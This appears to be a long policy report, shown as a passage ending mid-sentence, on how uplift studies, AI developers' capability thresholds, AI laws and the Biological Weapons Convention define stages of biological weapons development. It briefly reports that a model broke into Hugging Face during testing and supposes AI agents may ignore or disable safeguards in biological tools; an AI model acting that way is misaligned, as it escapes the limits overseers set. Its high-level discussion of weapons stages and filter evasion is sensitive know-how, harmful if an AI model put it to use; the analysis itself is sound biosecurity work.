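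If the novices had longer to work, that comparison somewhat overstates how well they did, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI systems often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help, so participants sometimes made the answers worse. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people had not yet learned to use the systems well. The measured uplift could therefore grow with practice, even if the models did not improve.

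None of this work was physical, and the problem sets were organized by academic field and question format rather than by stage of weapons development. The study is good evidence that AI can close much of the gap between novices and specialists on difficult written biology problems, but it did not measure how much of that ability carries over to a laboratory.

### Laboratory trials

The first tests of whether AI helps people do laboratory work were very small. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people follow basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no uplift from Claude, but all the participants did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to improve their results.

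*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had an OpenAI model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With such small groups, the difference could easily be chance. Participants could try again, but the paper's totals for the second round do not match its account of who succeeded. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, so the trial did not show what any participant could have done alone.

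The largest laboratory study is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked through tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Participants were randomly assigned to have either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

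The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent. That advantage was statistically significant among participants who attended nearly all sessions.

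Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all the tasks. It estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help may therefore have had no effect or even slightly reduced success. The interval also makes a threefold or fourfold increase look unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models on this kind of task. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

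In the same statistical model, AI's estimated effect on the chance of completing the whole core sequence was about 1.3 times, again with a wide interval. The 1.4 can't be multiplied across three tasks to give a near tripling, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the next, and success at one was sometimes a condition for starting another.

The low completion rates also made the trial less informative than its size suggests. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers also tracked 22 steps in the work, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached 21 of them. With more time, some of that progress might have led to completed work.

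The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure before the trial began, which would have made it hard to choose a more convenient one afterwards.

Building an existing virus from its published sequence is one way to acquire it, so it belongs to the acquisition stage of the five-stage scheme. The US DGOF definition covers that stage only for eradicated or extinct agents, so a developer relying on it would often not address the task that Hong and colleagues studied in their trial. They found modest uplift, but they supplied the laboratory and materials rather than asking participants to obtain them.

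*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the computer-based and laboratory results and suggests that AI gives much more uplift for digital work than for physical work. A difference in that direction is plausible, but its size is hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 is based on the accuracy of answers, while Hong and colleagues' figure of 1.4 is based on the number of tasks completed.

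### Hands-on skill and materials

Skeptics about AI and biological weapons argue that information was never the main obstacle. Participants in OpenAI's 2024 study found dangerous material online more easily than the company had expected. OpenAI noted that biological terrorism is still rare, and inferred that access to a laboratory and expertise was the more likely bottleneck. Romero-Severson and colleagues also regard skill as one of the main barriers for an untrained person. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words.

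Past attacks partly support the skeptics. The Rajneeshees had a working medical laboratory, and the Justice Department's suspect in the anthrax case had spent his career in one. Aum Shinrikyo failed despite having money and scientists. The participants in the Hong trial also seem to have needed something that text could not provide. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those who had AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping.

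Other findings suggest that laboratory work may be less of a barrier. Participants in the same trial learned to grow cells far more easily than the researchers had expected, even with only the internet, although specialists usually learn that skill from a mentor. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its eight-person pilot. Ho and Berg add that expert virologists do not single out manual skill as more important than other barriers, and that many people already have access to a suitable laboratory. A trained biologist with a grievance needs less help than the novices in these studies and may be better at recognizing when a model is wrong, so trials with novices cannot show how much AI would help such a person.

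Even if the skeptics are right, that does not justify a developer restricting only help with enhancement. Modifying a pathogen usually takes more laboratory skill than growing an ordinary one, so if lack of skill is what stops people, it should stop more of those who attempt enhancement. If materials are the main barrier, a model could do the most damage by helping people obtain them, including by helping them deceive a supplier. The Hong trial excluded the work of obtaining materials.

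The other reason for caution is that all three laboratory trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not hold for newer ones. Reflection says it has started laboratory trials for its more capable models but has not yet published any results. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Those decisions are evidence that the companies were uncertain, not that laboratory trials had measured uplift.

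### Stages without a public measurement

An October 2025 update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), states that AI helps more with some stages of weapons development than with others, and that the evidence remains limited and contested. The table counts only what the studies above measured separately for each stage, so it leaves out the planning trials by Anthropic and Reflection, which combined several steps in one score.

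| Stage | Studies that graded written plans for this stage | Hands-on trials with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | One | Not applicable |
| Acquisition | Two | Building a harmless virus from supplied materials |
| Magnification | Two | Growing harmless cells and bacteria on a small scale |
| Formulation | Two | None |
| Release | Two | None |

No public laboratory study has therefore measured formulation or release, or magnification at a scale that would matter for a weapon. Nobody in these trials had to persuade a real supplier to fill an order at the acquisition stage. Anthropic's system card includes a computer-based test involving the screening of DNA orders, but the test concerns the sequence ordered, not the customer's identity or purpose.

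Researchers have good reasons not to fill all of these gaps in public. A hands-on trial of formulation or release with a dangerous agent would be hazardous and hard to distinguish from weapons development. Researchers could use a harmless substitute, but an attacker might still learn something useful from detailed results. Even a table of scores alone could show which stages a particular model helps with most.

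OpenAI withheld most of its study's tasks and its grading guide, and based each task on a different agent so that the answers would not add up to a plan for any one weapon. It also limited the number of participants, because every repeat of the study exposes another group of people to the material. As a result, the study had only 100 participants, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

Secrecy also makes the companies' claims hard to check. Ho and Berg accept that some details are too dangerous to publish, but they point to omissions that this cannot explain. For example, Anthropic did not state the highest possible score in its planning trial, though publishing it would not have helped an attacker. The control group averaged 25 percent, so fivefold uplift would mean a score of 125 percent, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100. Anthropic's alternative test for the same level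 of risk was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which would also be impossible on that scale because it would require a score of 105 percent.

Some companies had published no trial of this kind. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. The table evidently left out older work such as OpenAI's 2024 study, so it understates what companies had done, but it suggests that few were running such trials on their newest models.

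A reasonable compromise would be to publish a trial's design, the number of participants, the scale and the decision that followed, but share the tasks and the scores for each stage only with vetted outside experts. Anthropic already shares its full assessment with its external testing partners. But people who write rules in public, including rules about which stages a model should help with, would not have the most relevant evidence.

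### The case for putting enhancement and pandemics first

The US research rules concentrate on enhancement partly because it could lead to the worst outcomes, and some biosecurity researchers want AI testing to have similar priorities. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluators should ask whether a model substantially simplifies, speeds up or enables work that could cause a new pandemic in people, an equivalent epidemic in animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm. They say that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is not enough, because the phrase is ambiguous and leaves out accidents.

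Their main reason is that outbreaks on this scale are hard to stop and could affect everyone. An attack with an agent that does not spread is terrible for its victims, but they do not pass it on to others. They also warn against assuming that natural pathogens are as dangerous as pathogens can get. Evolution may favor pathogens that do not kill their hosts too quickly, and a 2006 report from the US National Academies called it reasonable to expect that people could engineer something far worse than anything observed in nature. If so, the small death tolls of past attacks are a poor guide to how many people future attacks could kill.

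A narrow focus also has a practical advantage, because a rule confined to pandemic risks would affect few people. Most biology poses little risk to the public, and Pannu and colleagues want safeguards that do not hinder it. Students asking how to grow bacteria far outnumber people with a hostile purpose, so a model that treated every question about production or storage as suspicious would frustrate many users.

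The main reply is that known agents require fewer steps. Someone who wants to use an enhanced pathogen normally has to obtain a pathogen, modify it successfully and then complete the remaining stages. As an illustration, assume that each stage independently has a one-in-three chance of success. A person would then complete five stages about once in 243 attempts, but six stages, including modification, only about once in 729.

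On those numbers, an enhanced agent would have to do only three times as much harm to be equally worrying, and a pandemic could do thousands of times as much harm as any of the historical attacks. The extra step therefore does not outweigh the argument from scale. It would do so only if the chance of successful modification were much lower, which is possible for novices but less likely for a well-equipped laboratory.

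The reply is stronger when the known agent can spread from person to person, as some unmodified pathogens can. An attacker using one could cause harm on the scale that worries Pannu and colleagues without the additional step.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "enhanced" and "able to cause a pandemic" as the same thing. Pannu and colleagues argue from consequences, which supports strict limits on help with any pathogen that could spread widely, whether or not anyone has modified it. Their argument therefore gives little support to a rule that covers only modified pathogens. A developer that adopted their priority would need to cover acquisition and magnification for those pathogens too. It would still need a separate reason to refuse help with attacks like those of 1984 and 2001, which harmed people but had no prospect of causing a pandemic.

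## How AI developers and AI laws describe the stages

Most large AI developers have published some account of which biological threats their safeguards should address, in documents that set capability thresholds. These thresholds are levels of model ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a document, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

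These thresholds cover known agents much better than the US research definition does, because they depend on whether a model helps someone get a weapon rather than on whether an experiment changes an agent. However, they don't all name the same stages. Companies also use them to decide how well to protect a model, which is a separate decision from what questions the model should answer.

### OpenAI's thresholds

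OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model meets the High threshold if it can give novices meaningful help that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. The company requires robust safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model.

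A model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top danger class. It also reaches Critical if it could use connected tools and equipment to complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a "regulated or novel" biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

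The High threshold explicitly covers known agents, but its only verb for the novice's actions is "create". Read narrowly, that covers growing an agent or building a virus from its sequence, but not stealing a sample or releasing one. OpenAI almost certainly means more than that. Its 2024 study used "biological threat creation" for the whole process from ideation to release. The framework also describes the danger behind the High threshold as more frequent terror attacks with known threats, and an attack requires obtaining and releasing an agent. A company that copied only the threshold sentence would leave out this context.

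This wording may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another may have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Neither event involved biology, and the biology levels were still in use on October 30, when OpenAI released a model for biologists at approved organizations. OpenAI rated that model High, one level below Critical, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

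### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective July 8) also has two relevant thresholds, which the company elsewhere labels CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" non-novel chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

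This wording explicitly covers both obtaining and deploying a weapon, which OpenAI's leaves to interpretation. But it may be narrower than the equivalent threshold from May 2025, which referred to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, so a model that helped with any one of these could have met it. Read literally, the 2026 wording requires help with both obtaining a weapon and deploying it. The change from "or" to "and" may be accidental, since Anthropic's 2025 planning trial already asked participants for end-to-end plans. But a developer that used the sentence as a rule for individual requests would have to change "and" back to "or", because few people ask for help with everything at once.

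CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model reaches it if it can stand in for expertise that only a few hundred people have. With the model, a well-funded team that included recent PhDs could accomplish "end-to-end agent design and deployment" without recruiting one of those specialists. Anthropic says this work may include agent design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination. CB-2 is the only threshold compared in this section that mentions formulation, and it does so only for novel weapons. CB-1 covers the formulation of known agents only by implication, because a person who deploys a weapon has normally had to formulate it.

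Anthropic last revised the CB-2 wording in May 2026, saying it wanted "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). A year earlier, the corresponding threshold had covered substantial uplift to moderately resourced state weapons programs. Its examples included both novel design and the acceleration of existing processes, which a program could also want for a known agent.

Neither current threshold squarely describes a trained team working with a known agent, because CB-1 refers to people with basic backgrounds and CB-2 to novel weapons. OpenAI's two thresholds leave a similar gap between novices with known threats and experts with new ones. The gap has limited practical effect, because a model that can guide a novice can usually also help a biologist, and the safeguards that follow from CB-1 apply to everyone except trusted users with exemptions. It would matter more if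 a company used the thresholds to decide which requests were dangerous, since they don't squarely describe cases like the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which the suspect was an expert who used a known agent.

### Other companies and the Frontier Model Forum

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sets out how the forum's members worded their thresholds as of May 2025. Google DeepMind's threshold, which the company calls a critical capability level, was that a model could significantly assist a low-resourced actor with "dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. This wording names no stage and does not distinguish known from novel agents. "Protocols" suggests laboratory work, so the threshold fits production more easily than purchase. Google DeepMind's revision of September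 2025 refers to uplift in "reference scenarios" that leads to harm on a severe scale, from which an outsider can learn even less about the stages.

Meta's wording described small groups with low or moderate skills becoming able to complete complex chemical and biological workflows, or to carry out laboratory protocols consistently. It did not mention acquisition or release either, although the Frontier Model Forum left several of Meta's threat scenarios out of its comparison. Amazon's threshold was a non-expert being able to reliably "produce and deploy" a weapon. xAI, which is not in the comparison, took a different approach. Its August 2025 framework identified critical steps in common misuse scenarios and put safeguards there. All of these versions are at least a year old, so a developer that wants to borrow from them should check the current text first.

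OpenAI and Microsoft do not agree that a novel weapon is the more serious concern. OpenAI puts help for novices with known threats at High, below help for experts with new ones. Microsoft put a model in its top category if it helped an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or if it significantly lowered the barriers to a low-skilled person "developing and delivering a known CBRN threat" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear). This disagreement resembles the one over whether to put enhancement first.

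The Frontier Model Forum nevertheless sees an emerging consensus, with its members' thresholds being slight variations on whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to "obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats" compared with other resources. This summarizes the shared concern about non-experts well, but it makes the wording look more uniform than it was. Only Anthropic, of the six companies compared, used a word for obtaining, so someone who read just the summary would wrongly conclude that the whole industry had explicitly covered acquisition.

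The Forum is more cautious about the other parts of the definition, acknowledging that "significant" and "meaningful" leave a lot to each company's judgment. It finds no agreement on the baseline. A fixed year, such as OpenAI's 2021, prevents a company from declaring a model harmless because other AI systems have become just as dangerous, but it becomes less realistic as the resources available to everyone improve. The Forum finds full agreement only on the need to measure help for low-skilled people, though several companies have added thresholds for experts.

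The Forum suggests testing five abilities to judge whether a model has crossed the non-expert threshold: generating or assessing ideas for a threat, helping to acquire materials and equipment, helping with design and formulation, helping with release, and doing biological research autonomously. The first four correspond closely to stages in OpenAI's scheme. Magnification is not listed separately, but the Forum's example of help with design and formulation is troubleshooting protocols, which could include protocols for growing an agent.

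These tests are much closer than the thresholds to a list of activities that a model might decline to help with. But the Forum offers them for a different purpose. It recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when a company should investigate further or add safeguards, and notes that people who have the information may still need a laboratory and materials.

### Known or novel, unmodified or enhanced

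"Known" and "novel" in a developer's threshold do not always match "unmodified" and "enhanced" in research policy. Suppose that scientists altered a pathogen so that it spread more easily, and published what they had done. Somebody who repeats their work years later has produced an enhanced agent, and the increase in transmissibility is one of the seven DGOF outcomes. But the agent is already described in the literature and the work requires no new idea, so a developer could reasonably call it a known threat.

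The distinction also fails in the other direction, because a weapon based on an unmodified natural pathogen could be new if nobody has used that pathogen as a weapon before. OpenAI's phrase "novel threat vector" could cover such a weapon, since a vector could be a new way of spreading an existing agent. Anthropic's reference to agent design more strongly suggests a new organism or toxin. Neither company defines "known" or "novel" in the threshold itself.

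A developer that used the DGOF definition to decide what counts as novel would therefore wrongly treat repeating an old enhancement as the work of a world-leading specialist, and it could miss a new way of using an unmodified agent. The second part of OpenAI's Critical threshold covers "regulated" threats, which officials already know about, as well as novel ones, so a fully automated system that produced a regulated agent could be Critical even if it had not enhanced the agent.

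### Thresholds, usage policies and classifier rules

AI companies use three different texts. A company uses a capability threshold to decide how much protection a model needs, though people often cite the threshold as if it were a list of forbidden requests. In a public usage policy, the company tells customers what they may not do with its products. It also has internal rules, which it generally keeps private, for its classifiers, the automated filters that sort individual requests and answers.

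OpenAI's June 2025 account of its biology safeguards describes three separate measures. The company uses its High threshold to decide when a model needs more protection. Its monitors then check conversations for suspicious biological activity and block answers that look unsafe. It also enforces its ban on harmful use by suspending accounts, and in extreme cases it may contact the police. For dual-use questions, OpenAI relies on another public document, the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave.

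OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, defines three tiers of model ability for CBRN weapons. The examples in the lowest tier, where a model adds little danger, include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. A year earlier, OpenAI had written that it trains its models to withhold actionable steps on dual-use topics from the general public. These positions are consistent because the tiers describe how much a model could add to the overall danger, while the training determines what the public may receive. The lowest tier therefore shouldn't be read as a list of answers that OpenAI treats as safe to give anyone.

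OpenAI's biology model of October 2026 shows the same separation. According to Infobae, it has the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did not train it further and changed only the limits on what it will answer and who may use it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) accordingly puts safeguards and tests of dangerous ability under separate headings. Two products with the same underlying abilities can therefore follow different rules about answers, so nobody could work out those rules from the threshold.

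A company can even respond to a threshold without making its model refuse any particular kind of request. Anthropic recommends that any developer with a CB-1 model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It expects this to require restrictions on the model's behavior "and/or" ways to detect and act quickly on violations of the usage policy. Under either option, the developer decides which behavior to restrict or detect.

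Public usage policies are usually more specific about the stages. The Anthropic policy that took effect in September 2025 prohibited customers from producing, modifying, designing or illegally acquiring weapons and dangerous materials. It separately prohibited work on weaponization and delivery, and getting around regulatory controls to acquire weapons or their precursors. These terms cover most of the stages, including weaponization, which US research policy dropped after the Fink report, and they apply whether or not anyone modifies an agent. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 was shorter, but it also covered acquisition and release, because it prohibited the "development, procurement, or use" of weapons.

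A usage policy has its own weakness as a basis for definitions, because it addresses customers, who know what they are trying to do. A customer who grows bacteria for a vaccine knows that the rule against producing weapons does not apply. The model and its filters have only the request. "Do not acquire weapons illegally" is a clear instruction to a person, but it does not specify which questions about obtaining a pathogen a model should decline.

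Companies have to settle that in their internal rules, and they have some good reasons not to publish them. A detailed list of what a filter detects would help people rephrase their requests to get past it. But secrecy removes one of the main advantages of borrowing a public definition, because outsiders cannot check whether a classifier follows it. A company could publish the definition it started from and a general description of its exceptions, while keeping the detailed rules and examples private.

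None of the thresholds quoted above mentions DURC, PEPPs or DGOF research. Neither does OpenAI's 2025 account of its safeguards, which uses "dual use" in the ordinary sense and gives virology, immunology and genetic engineering as examples. The usage policies described here refer to weapons, not research categories. The public record therefore offers little evidence that the largest developers have based their rules on US research oversight. If any have, they most likely did so in their classifier rules, where few outsiders could tell. *BioTIER* has a "Biomedical DURC" tier, which shows that the label can at least reach the material people use to build and test such classifiers.

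The three kinds of text also change at different times. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values, including minimizing harm. OpenAI's dual-use practice had relied on an earlier version. The biology thresholds did not change that day. A citation of a company's "biology policy" needs to include both the document and its date.

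### AI agents that carry out several steps

Most of the thresholds describe a person who receives help, which makes them harder to apply to AI agents. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a Frontier Model Forum brief dated July 31, 2026, defines agents as systems that add planning, memory and the use of other software to a model, and can carry out complex tasks by themselves. The brief considers what happens when an agent operates specialized biological software, including programs that help scientists design molecules.

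The Forum describes two kinds of risk. AI agents could lower barriers for non-experts by choosing the right tool, operating it and explaining the results. They could also raise the ceiling of harm by helping capable people develop threats that would otherwise be impractical. The Forum adds that lowering barriers requires no advance in biology, because a person may only need easier access to what specialists can already do. An AI agent could also make a threat easier to carry out by managing tasks and revising a plan when circumstances change, even if the science stayed just as hard.

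That reasoning applies to known biological agents and to every stage. The rest of the brief is closer to the concerns of research oversight. The Frontier Model Forum defines the path to harm as one leading towards "modification, enhancement, circumvention, or orchestration of biological capability", and concentrates on tools that help with design, engineering or planning experiments. That focus is understandable in a document about design tools, but a company that treated it as a complete account of the risks from AI agents would pay too little attention to routine work such as finding suppliers, placing orders and scheduling production, none of which needs a biological tool.

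AI agents make it harder to apply a rule based on stages. A chatbot filter usually judges one request and one answer. According to the Forum, warning signs from an agent may be spread across many uses of software, so developers need separate ways to monitor it. Each step might look like ordinary laboratory administration, and only the sequence would suggest a weapon. For higher-risk work, the Forum suggests restricted access, additional authorization, logs and human review. It doubts that safeguards inside individual biological tools will be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

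The brief describes its findings as preliminary and bases them on discussions with experts and on other organizations' tests. It does not propose a new threshold. OpenAI's existing High and Critical thresholds already cover much of the problem. A novice who relies on an AI agent to create a known threat has received the kind of help that High describes, and the second part of Critical applies if the system completes the whole cycle alone. In practice, the work is hard to recognize when a system has divided it into many small steps.

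### Definitions in AI laws

Legislators and regulators have their own lists of stages, and some are broader than the companies' lists. The oldest of the four discussed here is in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers of certain powerful models to report to the US government. Part of its test for such a model was whether it could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. The order's text is still a useful source of wording because it covers acquisition and use, does not require an agent to be new or modified, and sets no minimum number of casualties.

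The European Union's wording is broader still. The Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code requires signatories to consider whether a model significantly lowers barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increases the impact they could achieve, in the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats this list in the same order.

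The EU list ends with "or materials", which is important for acquisition because someone who obtains a natural pathogen may not yet have a weapon but does have material related to one. The Code also covers accidents, which the companies' thresholds generally do not mention. It does not name formulation or production in quantity, although "development" could include both, and it sets no numerical floor for this category of risk.

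California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is narrower. Under its definition of catastrophic risk, a model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. One way it can do so is by providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon. The law therefore covers known agents and release, but does not name acquisition.

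"Creation" is harder to read broadly in California's law than in OpenAI's framework, because the law also includes "release", which would be unnecessary if "creation" covered every stage. Buying or stealing an existing pathogen is not creation in the ordinary sense. A court could still treat help with acquisition as part of the assistance in creating a weapon, at least when the person goes on to produce one. The phrase "expert-level" adds another limit, since a model might help someone obtain an agent through advice that takes no expertise.

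New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, originally set a higher threshold. The version legislators passed in June 2025 defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through the "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon, among other routes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, so the figure of 100 in older summaries is probably out of date. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

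The table compares wording. "Not named" means that no word refers specifically to that stage, though several of the broader terms could include it.

| Text | Obtaining | Making | Formulation | Release or use | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not named | Create | Not named | Not named | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Obtain | Create | Not named | Deploy | Catastrophic, with no number |
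| Anthropic, CB-2 | Not named | Agent design | Formulation | Dissemination | Comparable to COVID-19 |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Acquire | Design, synthesize | Not named | Use | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Acquisition | Design, development | Not named | Release, distribution, use | None |
| SB 53 | Not named | Creation | Not named | Release | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
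| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Not named | Creation | Not named | Use | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |

No text in the table specifically names magnification. The omission probably reflects an assumption that anyone who makes a weapon makes enough of it. That assumption is harmless in a definition of risk but less so in a rule for an AI system, because a user can ask how to produce more of an ordinary bacterium without mentioning a weapon. No text names the deception of suppliers either, but words such as "acquire" and "obtain" can cover it, as they do in the five-stage scheme.

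### Casualty and damage floors

The floors would exclude most of the biological attacks described earlier if a developer applied them to the attacks' actual results. The 2001 anthrax letters had too few victims to reach any numerical casualty floor, although the cost of decontaminating buildings might have reached the legal floors for damage. The Oregon attack of 1984 would pass California's casualty floor only if more than 50 of the illnesses counted as serious injuries. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attempts would reach none of the floors.

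A risk definition concerns what could happen, so the law may still cover a model that could have helped with those attacks, because the same help might contribute to something much worse. But if a developer used the casualty floor to decide which requests to refuse, it would have to predict how many people a stranger might hurt, and it would have no reason under that rule to refuse help with a plan to poison 20 people.

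OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document OpenAI wrote for the new laws uses a much lower threshold, which it summarizes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That summary leaves out serious injuries, which California's definition also counts. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because they have different purposes.

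OpenAI nevertheless describes levels of biological ability in almost identical words in both documents. Tier 2 in the legal document repeats the High threshold, and Tier 3 repeats Critical. The same sentence about creating known threats therefore appears beside two minimum death tolls, one at least 40 times the other. Either the ability to help a novice is dangerous at both scales, which is plausible, or the minimum has little influence on where the company draws the threshold. In both cases, the number is of little use for judging requests.

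Anthropic leaves the statutory definitions out of its main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as one example. Anthropic addresses the definition in California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a quotation from the policy is not evidence of how the company reads that law.

### What the laws require of a developer

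SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code mostly require developers to assess and manage risk. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The law does not list questions that a model must refuse. Refusing requests, monitoring accounts and limiting access could all be part of an adequate framework.

Because a company must follow its framework, the wording carries some legal weight. OpenAI identifies its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that California requires. In it, the company commits not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. This commitment applies to the model as a whole. A regulator could ask whether OpenAI had carried out the assessment it promised, but the framework has no provision on whether the model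 should have answered a particular question about growing bacteria.

California's law also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles the internet baseline in uplift studies, and it probably matters most for known agents, because scientists have published so much about them. It applies less readily to troubleshooting, because advice on one person's failed attempt may not be published anywhere.

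A developer could still use the verbs from these definitions. The EU list would make a good checklist for stages that a rule has overlooked, particularly acquisition and release, and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold would add formulation. But a model that refused to discuss acquiring or developing any dangerous material would be useless to a hospital laboratory. The original lists avoid that problem because they cover only weapons, attacks and related materials. None of the definitions quoted here provides a test for when ordinary bacteria become part of a weapon.

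## Treaty and criminal-law definitions based on purpose

Under the Biological Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion, an ordinary agent becomes part of a weapon when there is no peaceful justification for having that type of agent in that quantity. National criminal laws apply similar tests to individuals. Together, the convention and these laws cover acquisition and magnification much better than US research policy does, but an AI developer that borrows their definitions has to judge a user's purpose from what the user types.

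### Article I, phrase by phrase

The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In Article I, which the National Academies reprint, each member state undertakes never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the items described in two clauses. The first concerns biological agents and toxins, and the second concerns weapons, equipment and means of delivery.

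The verbs cover most of what a weapons program does before an attack. "Acquire" covers the acquisition stage, and "otherwise" makes the method irrelevant, so buying, stealing, collecting from nature and building from a published sequence all count. "Produce" and "stockpile" cover magnification. "Retain" covers people who obtained an agent for a legitimate reason but keep it to do harm, which is roughly what the US Justice Department believed about its suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks.

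"Develop" is the vaguest of the verbs in Article I. It presumably includes turning an agent into something usable but probably does not cover ideation. The article does not mention research or planning. A 1969 British draft would have banned research aimed at producing these weapons, but the negotiators left that clause out of the final text.

For agents and toxins, the ban applies to "types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Both terms are necessary because a hospital laboratory may have a good reason to keep a small sample of a dangerous bacterium for diagnostic tests, but no reason to keep a large stock. Read very literally, the "and" would let a state defend a huge stock by showing that the type was legitimate. That would defeat the purpose of the clause, and the usual view is that a state must be able to justify both the type and the quantity.

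The treaty recognizes "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccines do, and protective work includes developing detectors and masks. "Other peaceful purposes" is open-ended and includes diagnosis, treatment, farming, industry and ordinary science. The wording can cover nearly everything biologists do, including work with very dangerous natural pathogens.

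The clause on weapons and equipment instead covers items designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for protective work. In September 2001, the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without any agent in it, to learn how well such a bomb would work. US officials considered the project defensive. Critics replied that a bomb is a means of delivery whatever its owner plans. The dispute shows that even specialists who know exactly what someone built can disagree about its purpose.

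Three things that matter to AI developers are missing from the text:

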